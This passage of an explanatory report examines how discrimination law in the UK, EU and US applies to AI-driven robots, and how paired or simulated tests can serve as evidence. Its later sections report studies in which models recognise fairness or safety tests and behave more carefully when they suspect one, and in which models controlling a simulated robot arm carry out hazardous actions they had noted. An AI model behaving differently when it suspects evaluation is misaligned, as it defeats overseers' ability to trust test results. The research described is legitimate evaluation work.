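Motive matters less in UK and EU law. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. The leading case on motive, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), arose under an earlier statute. The council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

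The EU's Race Equality Directive similarly defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company that mounted meters out of customers' reach, more than six metres up, in a mainly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere. The court ruled that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even though the policy also affected residents who were not Roma.

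A paired test result therefore fits these definitions more easily than the American one, but some doubt remains. When a criterion is not itself the protected characteristic, British courts ask why the decision-maker acted as it did, consciously or unconsciously, and that question is hard to apply to a neural network. Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect matters because neither system has a general defence of justification for direct race discrimination, while indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group, is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

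Azeem and colleagues mix up the American terms in their 2024 preprint. They correctly define direct discrimination as worse treatment because of a personal characteristic, but give "disparate impacts" as the example of US legal protection against it. Direct discrimination corresponds to disparate treatment in US law, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. Their tests change only the description of the person, so they test for disparate treatment. A reader misled by this error might think that a business-necessity defence applied to the results, or that the recent changes to federal enforcement had removed the legal basis for acting on them.

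### Federal enforcement since April 2025

Those changes began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. The order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). An executive order can change which cases agencies pursue and which regulations they keep, but it cannot repeal a statute.

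The EEOC stopped investigating charges based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan, citing the growing use in employment of AI tools that can contain biases. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the order makes it hard for the agency to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally.

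In housing, HUD announced in September 2025 that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts. By early December, it did not appear to have issued a final rule.

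The Justice Department went further in December 2025, when it removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department also rescinded its own disparate impact standard in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The most far-reaching legal argument came in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its reasoning is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid them. It would allow impact claims only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and it proposes these limits:

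- An employer need show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The worker must prove, from the first pleading onward, that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The worker must also identify an alternative that is equally effective and has less impact.

Former agency leaders dispute this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the treatment and impact provisions of Title VII as compatible. The objection has force, because Congress put the impact claim into the statute in 1991 and the Court has never struck it down.

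The proposed limits would make a claim over the three-second robot much harder to win. The hospital could defend a fixed wait as a simple way to keep deliveries on schedule. Its defence would be weaker if it had seen that waiting for a clear doorway was quicker and had still refused to change, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that rejecting an equally effective alternative can support an inference of intent. The limits would not affect a disparate treatment claim over the robot that waits less often for Black visitors. The opinion also allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and a lawyer would use a paired test as evidence of that kind.

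The EEOC may soon rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. The EEOC's withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines.

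### The claims that remain

Private workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, because the 1991 provisions remain law unless Congress repeals them or the courts strike them down. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the June 2026 opinion does not bind private employers, and judges are free to reject it. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact even if the guidelines are eliminated. The opinion expressly does not address disparate-impact claims based on age, which rest on a different statute.

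*Inclusive Communities* likewise remains good law in housing whatever HUD does with its regulations. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, repeal would not end disparate-impact claims but would make them harder to enforce, because courts would have to settle questions that the regulations now answer. Private plaintiffs are in a worse position under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations issued under it. When an agency repeals those regulations, therefore, no one can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI against the programmes it funds.

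State law does not depend on federal enforcement policy. California, for example, recognises disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, and an Illinois law effective from January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. A state agency could therefore challenge a neutral rule that burdens one group even when its federal counterpart would not. The agency would still need evidence of how the rule affects real people, which matched pairs cannot provide.

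## Which laws reach a robot's conduct, and who can use test evidence

A claim of either kind also needs a statute that covers the place where the robot works and a plaintiff who is entitled to sue. Congress wrote separate discrimination statutes for hotels, contracts, housing and jobs, each with its own list of protected characteristics, rather than one general law. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no US rule specifically on discrimination by robots, and no reported lawsuit over race or sex discrimination in a robot's movements.

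In the closest episode, which concerned disability, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported in 2019 that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road, and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots. The problem was clear without a paired test, because someone on foot could have stepped onto the pavement elsewhere.

### Coverage by setting

| Setting | Main federal laws | Characteristics covered | Main gap |
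|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel or restaurant | Title II of the Civil Rights Act; section 1981; Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Race, colour, religion, national origin, disability | Sex |
| Shop | Section 1981; ADA | Race, disability | Sex, religion; customers who can still buy |
| Hospital | Title VI; section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act; ADA | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Religion; perhaps visitors |
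| Workplace | Title VII; ADA; Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age from 40 | People who are not employees |
| Apartment building | Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, families with children | Some services after a tenant moves in |
| Public street | ADA, for government services | Disability | Race and sex, if a private company runs the robot |

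Title II covers hotels, restaurants, petrol stations, cinemas, theatres and stadiums. *Public Accommodations* (2023), in the United States Code, guarantees everyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services without discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin. It does not list sex, so a hotel robot that always served women last would not violate Title II. It does not list ordinary shops or hospitals either, but Title II can apply to a building that contains a covered restaurant and serves the restaurant's customers, which might include a hospital with a public cafeteria.

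The words "full and equal enjoyment" seem broad enough to cover slow service. If a hotel robot brings towels to white guests in 10 minutes and to Black guests in 30, the Black guests receive worse service even though they get their towels. But private plaintiffs can win only a court order and legal fees, so few people would sue over one late delivery.

In shops, the main federal law on race is section 1981, which dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. It allows damages but covers only intentional discrimination, so a plaintiff would have to overcome doubts about whether a robot can discriminate intentionally. The plaintiff must also show that the robot interfered with a contract. In *Arguello v. Conoco* (2003), a petrol station clerk had racially insulted a customer, but a federal appeals court rejected her claim because she had completed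 her purchase. A shop robot that kept twice as far from Black customers as from others would therefore be hard to challenge if Black customers could still buy what they came for. Hotel guests have a stronger case, because section 1981 also protects the benefits of an existing contract, and prompt service may be one of them.

Courts have not settled how far section 1981 protects people before they make a contract. The Supreme Court left the question open in 2020 in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (reproduced on FindLaw). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that the law must cover every stage of making a contract. Otherwise, she wrote, a lender could require one reference letter from white borrowers and five from Black borrowers. A robot that makes Black customers wait longer in line creates a similar obstacle, though a much smaller one.

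Most hospitals receive federal money, so Title VI and section 1557 apply to them. These laws prohibit discrimination in funded programmes, but it is unclear whether they protect a visitor who is only walking down a corridor. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under section 1557 and a similar funding law. A visitor who lost four seconds and felt humiliated could therefore hope for little more than a court order.

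A disabled visitor has a stronger claim. Title III of the ADA covers private hotels, restaurants, shops and hospitals, and requires "reasonable modifications" when disabled people need them for equal access. A wheelchair user could ask the hospital to make its robot wait until the doorway is clear instead of for only three seconds. She would not have to prove that anyone meant to exclude her, and would use the test mainly to show how much more time she needs. As under Title II, she could win a court order but not damages.

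Employees have the clearest protection against small, repeated harms. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker must show some harm to a term or condition of employment, but the harm does not have to be significant. A nurse who has to stop for the robot 20 times a shift has a much better argument than a visitor who stops once.

The Fair Housing Act covers services and facilities connected with a rental, though courts disagree about how far this protection extends after a tenant moves in. A robot that fails to deliver parcels to some tenants denies them a service more clearly than one that passes too close to them in the lobby.

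The largest gap is on the street, where a pedestrian usually has no contract with the company whose robot or car goes by and is not in a covered place such as a hotel or restaurant. These statutes would therefore give the pedestrians in the FairYield scenarios little protection if a private car yielded to them less often because of race. They could sue for negligence if the car hit them, but not if it only made them wait.

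State laws fill some of the gaps. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments of every kind and a longer list of characteristics, including sex and sexual orientation. It provides at least $4,000 in damages for each violation. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the California Supreme Court applied it to businesses that gave women discounts, so even a modest difference in service can violate the Act. But the Act requires intentional discrimination, except for violations of the ADA.

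### Proving that race made the difference

In *Comcast*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff under section 1981 must prove that race was a but-for cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened otherwise. A Black-owned television company had sued Comcast for refusing to carry its channels. The Court focused on what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white, and rejected the company's argument that race need only have played some role.

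A paired test answers that question for a group, but a plaintiff has to answer it for herself. Suppose a restaurant robot cuts off 10 percent of white guests and 15 percent of Black guests at the door. Of every 15 Black guests it cuts off, about 10 would have had to stop anyway. If the bias never works in a Black guest's favour, then

probability that race made the difference = 1 − (white cut-off rate ÷ Black cut-off rate)

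which here is one in three. Civil courts usually require a fact to be more likely than not, so these figures alone would not prove any one guest's case, however many pairs the test included. They could do so only if the robot cut off Black guests more than twice as often.

A recording of the guest's own encounter could be better evidence. If an expert replayed it many times, and the robot nearly always went ahead of the guest but nearly always waited for a white guest in the same position, this would be strong evidence of but-for causation in that encounter.

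Title VII's motivating-factor test is easier for plaintiffs to meet. The *Comcast* opinion explains that an employer can avoid damages, but not liability, by proving it would have acted the same way without the discriminatory motive.

### Whether a tester can sue

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Someone who sets out to find discrimination can still meet this requirement. In *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958), the Supreme Court allowed a Black man to challenge segregated seating on buses in Memphis even though he may have boarded only to sue.

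The leading case on paired testing is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it had some. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she did not want an apartment, because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about available housing. The case would apply directly to a rental office robot that gave Black people false answers about available apartments. It is less helpful to a tester when a robot cuts in front of her in the lobby, because the robot has not given her false information.

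The Supreme Court left the question of tester standing open in *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer, a wheelchair user, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites did not say whether they had accessible rooms, though she did not intend to stay at them. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether she could sue. She then dropped her claims, and the Court dismissed the case. Justice Clarence Thomas would have ruled against her because the ADA prohibits discrimination but, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not create a right to information.

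His reasoning would be less of an obstacle for a tester who meets the robot in person, because she would have received the worse treatment herself. In *Houston v. Marod Supermarkets* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a disabled tester to sue a supermarket he had visited. To get an order about future conduct, a plaintiff must also show that she is likely to face the problem again. A regular patient can show this more easily than a tester hired for one afternoon.

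Testers have a harder time suing under section 1981. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let two Black testers sue an employer under Title VII but not under section 1981, because they had not really wanted the job. Someone testing a robot could reduce this problem by actually buying the meal or renting the room.

### Organisations that run tests

Groups that run paired tests have often sued in their own names. In *Havens*, the Supreme Court allowed a housing group to do this because the false information had disrupted its counselling and referral services. Many lower courts later went further and counted money a group had spent to counter discrimination as an injury.

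The Supreme Court rejected that broader reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug. It held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by investigating or campaigning against conduct it opposes. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), a challenge to software that screens tenants for criminal records. The housing group had documented the resources it diverted to the problem, but the court held that these costs were not an injury.

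Other appeals courts are also limiting when organisations can sue. The Fifth Circuit (2023) had already ordered the dismissal of a case by a Louisiana group that had sent testers to an apartment complex for several years. In *AZ Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* (2026), the Ninth Circuit overruled its generous precedents on organisational standing. Running a service does not guarantee standing either. According to 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing*, an appeals court found that two nonprofit legal-services organisations lacked standing to challenge a Texas immigration law.

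*Wisconsin Voter Alliance v. Millis* explains that a group can still sue if its members have suffered concrete injuries, or if the defendant has directly interfered with its core activities. For example, a charity that escorts patients to appointments might have standing if a hospital robot repeatedly delayed its Black volunteers. The money the charity spent on paired tests would not give it standing.

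These limits affect individuals less. In 2025, a federal court in the Western District of Tennessee refused to apply the *Alliance* rule to a person suing under the Fair Housing Act over his own treatment. A group can therefore still pay for tests and give the results to someone the robot treated worse. State courts also set their own standing rules. In California, people can sue a business under the Unruh Act if they encountered its discriminatory policy while genuinely intending to use its services.

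### Simulated testers

A simulated tester could not have standing, because a robot that drives in front of a computer figure injures nobody. The researcher who ran the simulation has not been treated worse either, and after *Alliance*, the cost of running it is not enough to give the researcher standing.

An expert witness can still use simulation results to support a real plaintiff's case if the judge accepts the method as reliable. The expert would have to show that the simulation used the same software version, prompt and detection threshold as the robot the plaintiff met. The results could also help show that the plaintiff is likely to be harmed again. If a Black plaintiff meets the robot 104 times a year and it cuts off Black visitors five percentage points more often, she can expect to be cut off about five extra times a year.

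Public authorities can sue without having been injured themselves. Under Title II, the US Attorney General can sue if there is "reasonable cause" to believe that a pattern of discrimination exists. A large gap in simulated tests might justify an investigation, and investigators could then send live testers to confirm it.

### Who answers for the robot

The operator, such as a hospital, is usually the easiest party to sue because it chose the robot, controls the building and has direct duties to employees and the public. Title III of the ADA applies to whoever owns, leases or operates the place, which normally excludes a manufacturer that only sold the robot. Operators may also find it hard to blame the software. In Connecticut, a law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

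The main question in *Mobley v. Workday*, the nearest pending case, is whether suppliers are liable too. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to screen job applicants, disadvantages people by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 the court let Mobley proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

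A June 2026 ruling strengthened the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a supplier acting as an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to deny the applicants class status and break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

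The tenant-screening case shows how such an argument can succeed. The Second Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude any type of defendant, but that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal of housing. The landlord had chosen which criminal records mattered and made the final decision. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026), those independent decisions broke the chain of causation.

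A robot's manufacturer would find this defence harder to use. The landlord could overrule the report, but nobody at the hospital reviews the robot's choice in the half second before it reaches the door. The hospital has in effect delegated that choice, much as employers allegedly delegated screening to Workday. The manufacturer has a stronger defence if the hospital itself set the waiting time to three seconds.

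The company that developed the language model is further removed from the robot's conduct, because it usually sells a general-purpose model, while the manufacturer writes the prompt and decides how much weight the planner gives the model's answer. Replaying one component at a time would help a court divide responsibility. In the earlier example, the person detector accounted for 25 of the 30 percentage points, so most of the evidence would point to whoever supplied or chose the detector.

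Plaintiffs may struggle to get the recordings and test results they need. In May 2026, the court in *Mobley* ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because it found that Workday did not control that data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A robot manufacturer could similarly keep its paired tests confidential and say that the encounter logs belong to the hospital. Independent tests are valuable partly because the defendant cannot withhold them.

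### Situation testing in European courts

European lawyers call paired testing "situation testing". French courts accept it even in criminal cases. In 2002, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, allowed evidence from tests that the campaign group SOS Racisme had carried out at nightclubs. Since 2006, the French criminal code has stated that discrimination is still an offence when the victim asked for the service only to expose discrimination. In 2008, Sweden's Supreme Court awarded compensation to students who had tested a Gothenburg nightclub.

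EU law does not require every country to accept such tests, but it makes them more useful in courts that accept them. Under the Race Equality Directive, a claimant first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. A hospital whose robot had waited less often for Black testers would therefore have to explain the gap. In US courts, the burden of proving discrimination stays with the plaintiff.

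This rule is especially important for systems that are hard to inspect. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system in which workers could not tell how their employer set their wages. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A claimant could make a similar argument about a robot whose actions cannot be usefully explained from its model, although the Court has not applied *Danfoss* to a robot.

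EU protection against discrimination varies by characteristic. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in employment, healthcare, housing and services open to the public, and sex discrimination in employment and most services. Its general directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment, so a hospital visitor's protection from discrimination on those grounds depends mainly on national law. New EU product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but do not provide compensation for discrimination alone.

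### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market. It places its main duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The second is AI that is itself a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, when the product needs an outside safety assessment.

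Giving way at a doorway is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the hospital robot would be high-risk only through the product rules, if at all. Even then, for some products the Act applies mainly through existing safety legislation. A robot that also decided which emergency patient to help first could be high-risk as a listed use, because the list includes emergency patient triage.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act does not prescribe a paired test, but a developer could use one to check for such biases, and the logs would help others replay an encounter. These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August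 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also allows simulation evidence to be used without a victim. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act's rules can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can investigate. For the listed uses, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test of the system if its documentation does not show whether it discriminates. A researcher whose only evidence comes from simulated visitors could therefore prompt an official inquiry into a patient-triage robot, but would need another legal basis for a complaint about who goes through a door first.

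## What scenario tests cannot show

A judge or regulator who accepts a paired test as evidence still needs to know how far its result generalizes. A robot that treated people equally in 500 doorway scenes may still treat them unequally at lifts, in scenes that look less like a test, or after its next software update.

### Choosing scenes from the robot's own records

Even a large study can cover a narrow range of situations. The 8,047 tests in HUD's 2012 housing study covered only initial inquiries by well-qualified home seekers. Turner and colleagues note that such tests miss discrimination in advertising. They also note that in most of the metropolitan areas, the average Black, Hispanic or Asian household earned less than the testers claimed to. PRRAC, a civil rights policy organisation, adds that averages for a whole metropolitan area can hide worse treatment in mostly white neighbourhoods.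 The researchers looked for this pattern and found none, but PRRAC thinks only more targeted testing could settle whether it exists.

HUD's researchers drew their tests from real advertisements, but most tests of robot models use invented scenes, so the results depend on what the test's writer thought of. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) widened the range by taking activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government record of how people spend their days. The researchers paired each of 268 activities with race, gender and political outlook, making 804 combinations, and had a model play characters from each group. They collected 506 cases in which the groups chose differently.

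When a scenario showed no clear difference, Alexander and colleagues generated another, up to three times. They state that the resulting figure, 63 percent, is not an estimate of how common bias is. This kind of search is a good way to find scenes worth testing, but to estimate how often a robot treats people unequally, researchers need scenes in the same proportions as the robot encounters them.

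Two OpenAI studies show how to build tests from deployment logs. In one, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content where OpenAI also had a set of prompts selected for being difficult, the method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on those prompts.

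Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, turned logged conversations into matched pairs by changing the user's name. Across all requests, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate was above 2 percent when users asked for a story. A researcher who invented the requests could therefore have got almost any average between those figures by changing the share of story requests.

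For the hospital robot, the procedure would be:

1. Draw doorway encounters at random from several weeks of recordings, including nights and weekends.
2. Keep each recording up to the moment before the robot first responds to the person.
3. Make matched versions of the scene that differ only in the person's apparent group.
4. Run the robot's software on each version and record its next action.

The test has to stop at the next action because the rest of the recording shows how a real person reacted to what the robot originally did. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat for the same reason.

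A random sample can miss rare scenes. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a patient on a trolley, a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Researchers can include more of the rare scenes and then weight each kind of scene by its share of real encounters.

The robot's logs leave out anyone its detector missed, so researchers should pick moments from a fixed camera's recording instead of the robot's list of detected people.

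Outside researchers rarely have access to such records. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Recordings from a similar hospital would probably be a usable but weaker substitute too. A researcher with no recordings could spend a few days at the doors counting who arrives, how fast and with what.

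### When the question changes the answer

The same model can look fair or biased depending on how researchers present the decision. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications per field from AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, and changed only the names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, each asking the model to rate one application, accept or reject one, or rank four together.

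The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. However, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049, but the data are too uncertain to show that list position matters more than demographic group.

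In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty against Black applicants larger than 0.052 places, which is below the largest penalty in the aid study, 0.067. To do so, they had to add 600 sets of applications after seeing the first results. In lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study. When they planted known biases in the triage data, they recovered the large ones but could not clearly distinguish the small ones from zero. The study is good evidence against large effects of names in short applications, but it provides no evidence about faces, voices or movement.

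The researchers also came close to reporting a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions, ratings of Black applicants seemed to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. This happened because the schedule that matched names to applications had given the Black names weaker applications in that part of the study. The difference vanished when they compared only the applications that both groups shared. A doorway test can go wrong in the same way if, for example, a camera fault removes more of one group's easy scenes. Researchers should check that both groups met the same scenes in every subset of the data they analyse.

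Other matched audits did find gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. Eight models had a significant race gap after correction for multiple testing, and seven of those favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. These results conflict less with Vohra and Ravikiran's than they seem to, because only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, was in both audits. It favoured Black names by about one point in Gao, Jiang and Yan's larger audit and leaned slightly the same way in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings.

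Adding details to a prompt can produce a gap where a simpler test finds none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought them back.

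These models are old now, but the instability still matters for a tester. Nobody could have predicted from the short prompts which details would produce a gap. The models' written reasoning didn't help either, because it never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name changed the decision.

A robot's prompt also contains details of this kind. An instruction that linen must arrive within ten minutes resembles the top-10-percent rule, because it makes the robot less likely to wait for anyone. Researchers should test the hospital's exact prompt and several reasonable variations, and report the gap for each. If the prompt lists the possible actions, half the runs should list "wait" first and half "proceed". If the robot sometimes has to choose between two people who call it at once, researchers should test that decision separately, because a robot that treats people equally when it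 meets them one at a time may not do so when it has to choose between them.

### Scenes that look like tests

A model that recognises a fairness test may behave more carefully than it would at work. Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by showing each model its own earlier request in a new session and asking what the request had been for. They put the question in two ways. One let the models answer in their own words, and the other had them choose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias":

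| What the model had seen | Called it a fairness test, own words | Chose it from the list |
|---|---|---|
| One application under four names, one per race | 89% | 100% |
| One application four times, differing only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Four different applications, with race balanced across them | 2% | 70% |
| Four different applications, with no racial contrast | 5% | 74% |
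| A single application | 0% | about 50% |

The list produces much higher figures, even for requests that did not test anything about race, so it largely measures how readily a model accepts a suggestion. The open question is a better guide to whether a model recognises a test, although a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

The models always ranked the four applications equally when only the names or only a hobby differed. They may have had a preference that the equal ranks didn't show, or they may have given identical texts the same rank, which the instructions allowed. This kind of comparison therefore can't reveal much about bias.

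A doorway test is harder for a robot to recognize as a test because the robot meets one visitor at a time. If researchers reset it between visitors, it cannot compare them. The scene could still reveal the test if the corridor is oddly empty, with tape on the floor, a camera on a tripod and reflective markers on the visitor's clothes. If the robot's memory stays on, it may also detect that people in the same grey shirt keep arriving at the same door at the same pace.

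Cues that reveal a test matter for language models in general. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 99 to 100 percent of conventional test transcripts as tests, mostly because of their format, but only 5 percent of real conversations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates cues in the surroundings from cues in the task, since a model may reasonably suspect a test when it gets a high-stakes job that nobody would yet give it. A test in which a robot must decide which of two strangers to rescue would therefore be harder to disguise than one in which it does an ordinary job, such as carrying linen through a door.

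The best evidence on whether models suspect a test when they control robots comes from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of safety tests using a simulated robot arm. In early versions, models faced a hazard immediately and often suspected a test. Alt then put one or two harmless jobs before each hazard. In the final version, models with visible reasoning voiced suspicion in 19 percent of single-answer tests and 6 percent of tests in which they controlled the robot step by step. Suspicion was associated with better behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted dangerously in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to get right.

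Hospital researchers can mix test encounters into the robot's normal deliveries and use cameras that are already on the ceiling. Afterwards they can show the robot's pictures to people and, in a separate session, to a model, and ask an open question about what is happening. An action model that produces no text can't answer such a question, so researchers can instead compare how often the robot waits in staged meetings and in similar unstaged ones. If it waits 95 percent of the time in staged meetings and 80 percent in unstaged ones, something about the staging has changed its behaviour.

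Disguising a test makes its results less precise. Vohra and Ravikiran hid the racial contrast by giving the four candidates applications of different quality, which added variation unrelated to race. They needed five times as many sets of applications to halve the width of their confidence interval. In a doorway test, the loss of precision depends on whether researchers add variety within pairs or between them. If the two visitors in a pair wear different clothes and arrive at different moments, their results may become almost unrelated. In the earlier example of a five-point gap, that raises the number of pairs needed from 218 to 689. Researchers need fewer pairs if they vary clothes, doors and times between pairs and keep each pair closely matched. Disguised tests on a working ward also expose patients and staff to an experiment they haven't agreed to, so the hospital has to approve the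 tests first.

### From the simulator to the ward

A model's answers to questions about a robot can be a poor guide to how it controls one. Alt gave six models the same 11 hazardous tasks in several forms. The models chose the dangerous action in 14 percent of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and carried it out in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 80 percent, while the three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had no measurable rise. In most of the dangerous episodes, the model had noted the hazard before acting. These tests concern safety rather than discrimination, but they are a strong reason to doubt a robot's fairness when the only evidence for it is text.

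Simulators make errors, which researchers can measure by running the same robot software in simulation and on real robots. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the simulated and real rankings of five versions of a robot's software had a Kendall's τ of 0.60, equivalent to agreeing on eight of ten comparisons. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two versions in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one version succeeded 40 percent of the time on real robots and 37.5 percent in simulation, while the other succeeded 35 percent of the time on real robots and 73.75 percent in simulation. An error that large for only one of two groups of people would exceed any plausible discrimination gap.

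Both experiments used robots that handle objects. Simulating a doorway is harder, because the simulator also has to predict what people do. A survey of robots that navigate among people, *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), attributes failures outside the simulator to unmodelled human behaviour, noisy perception and people hidden from view.

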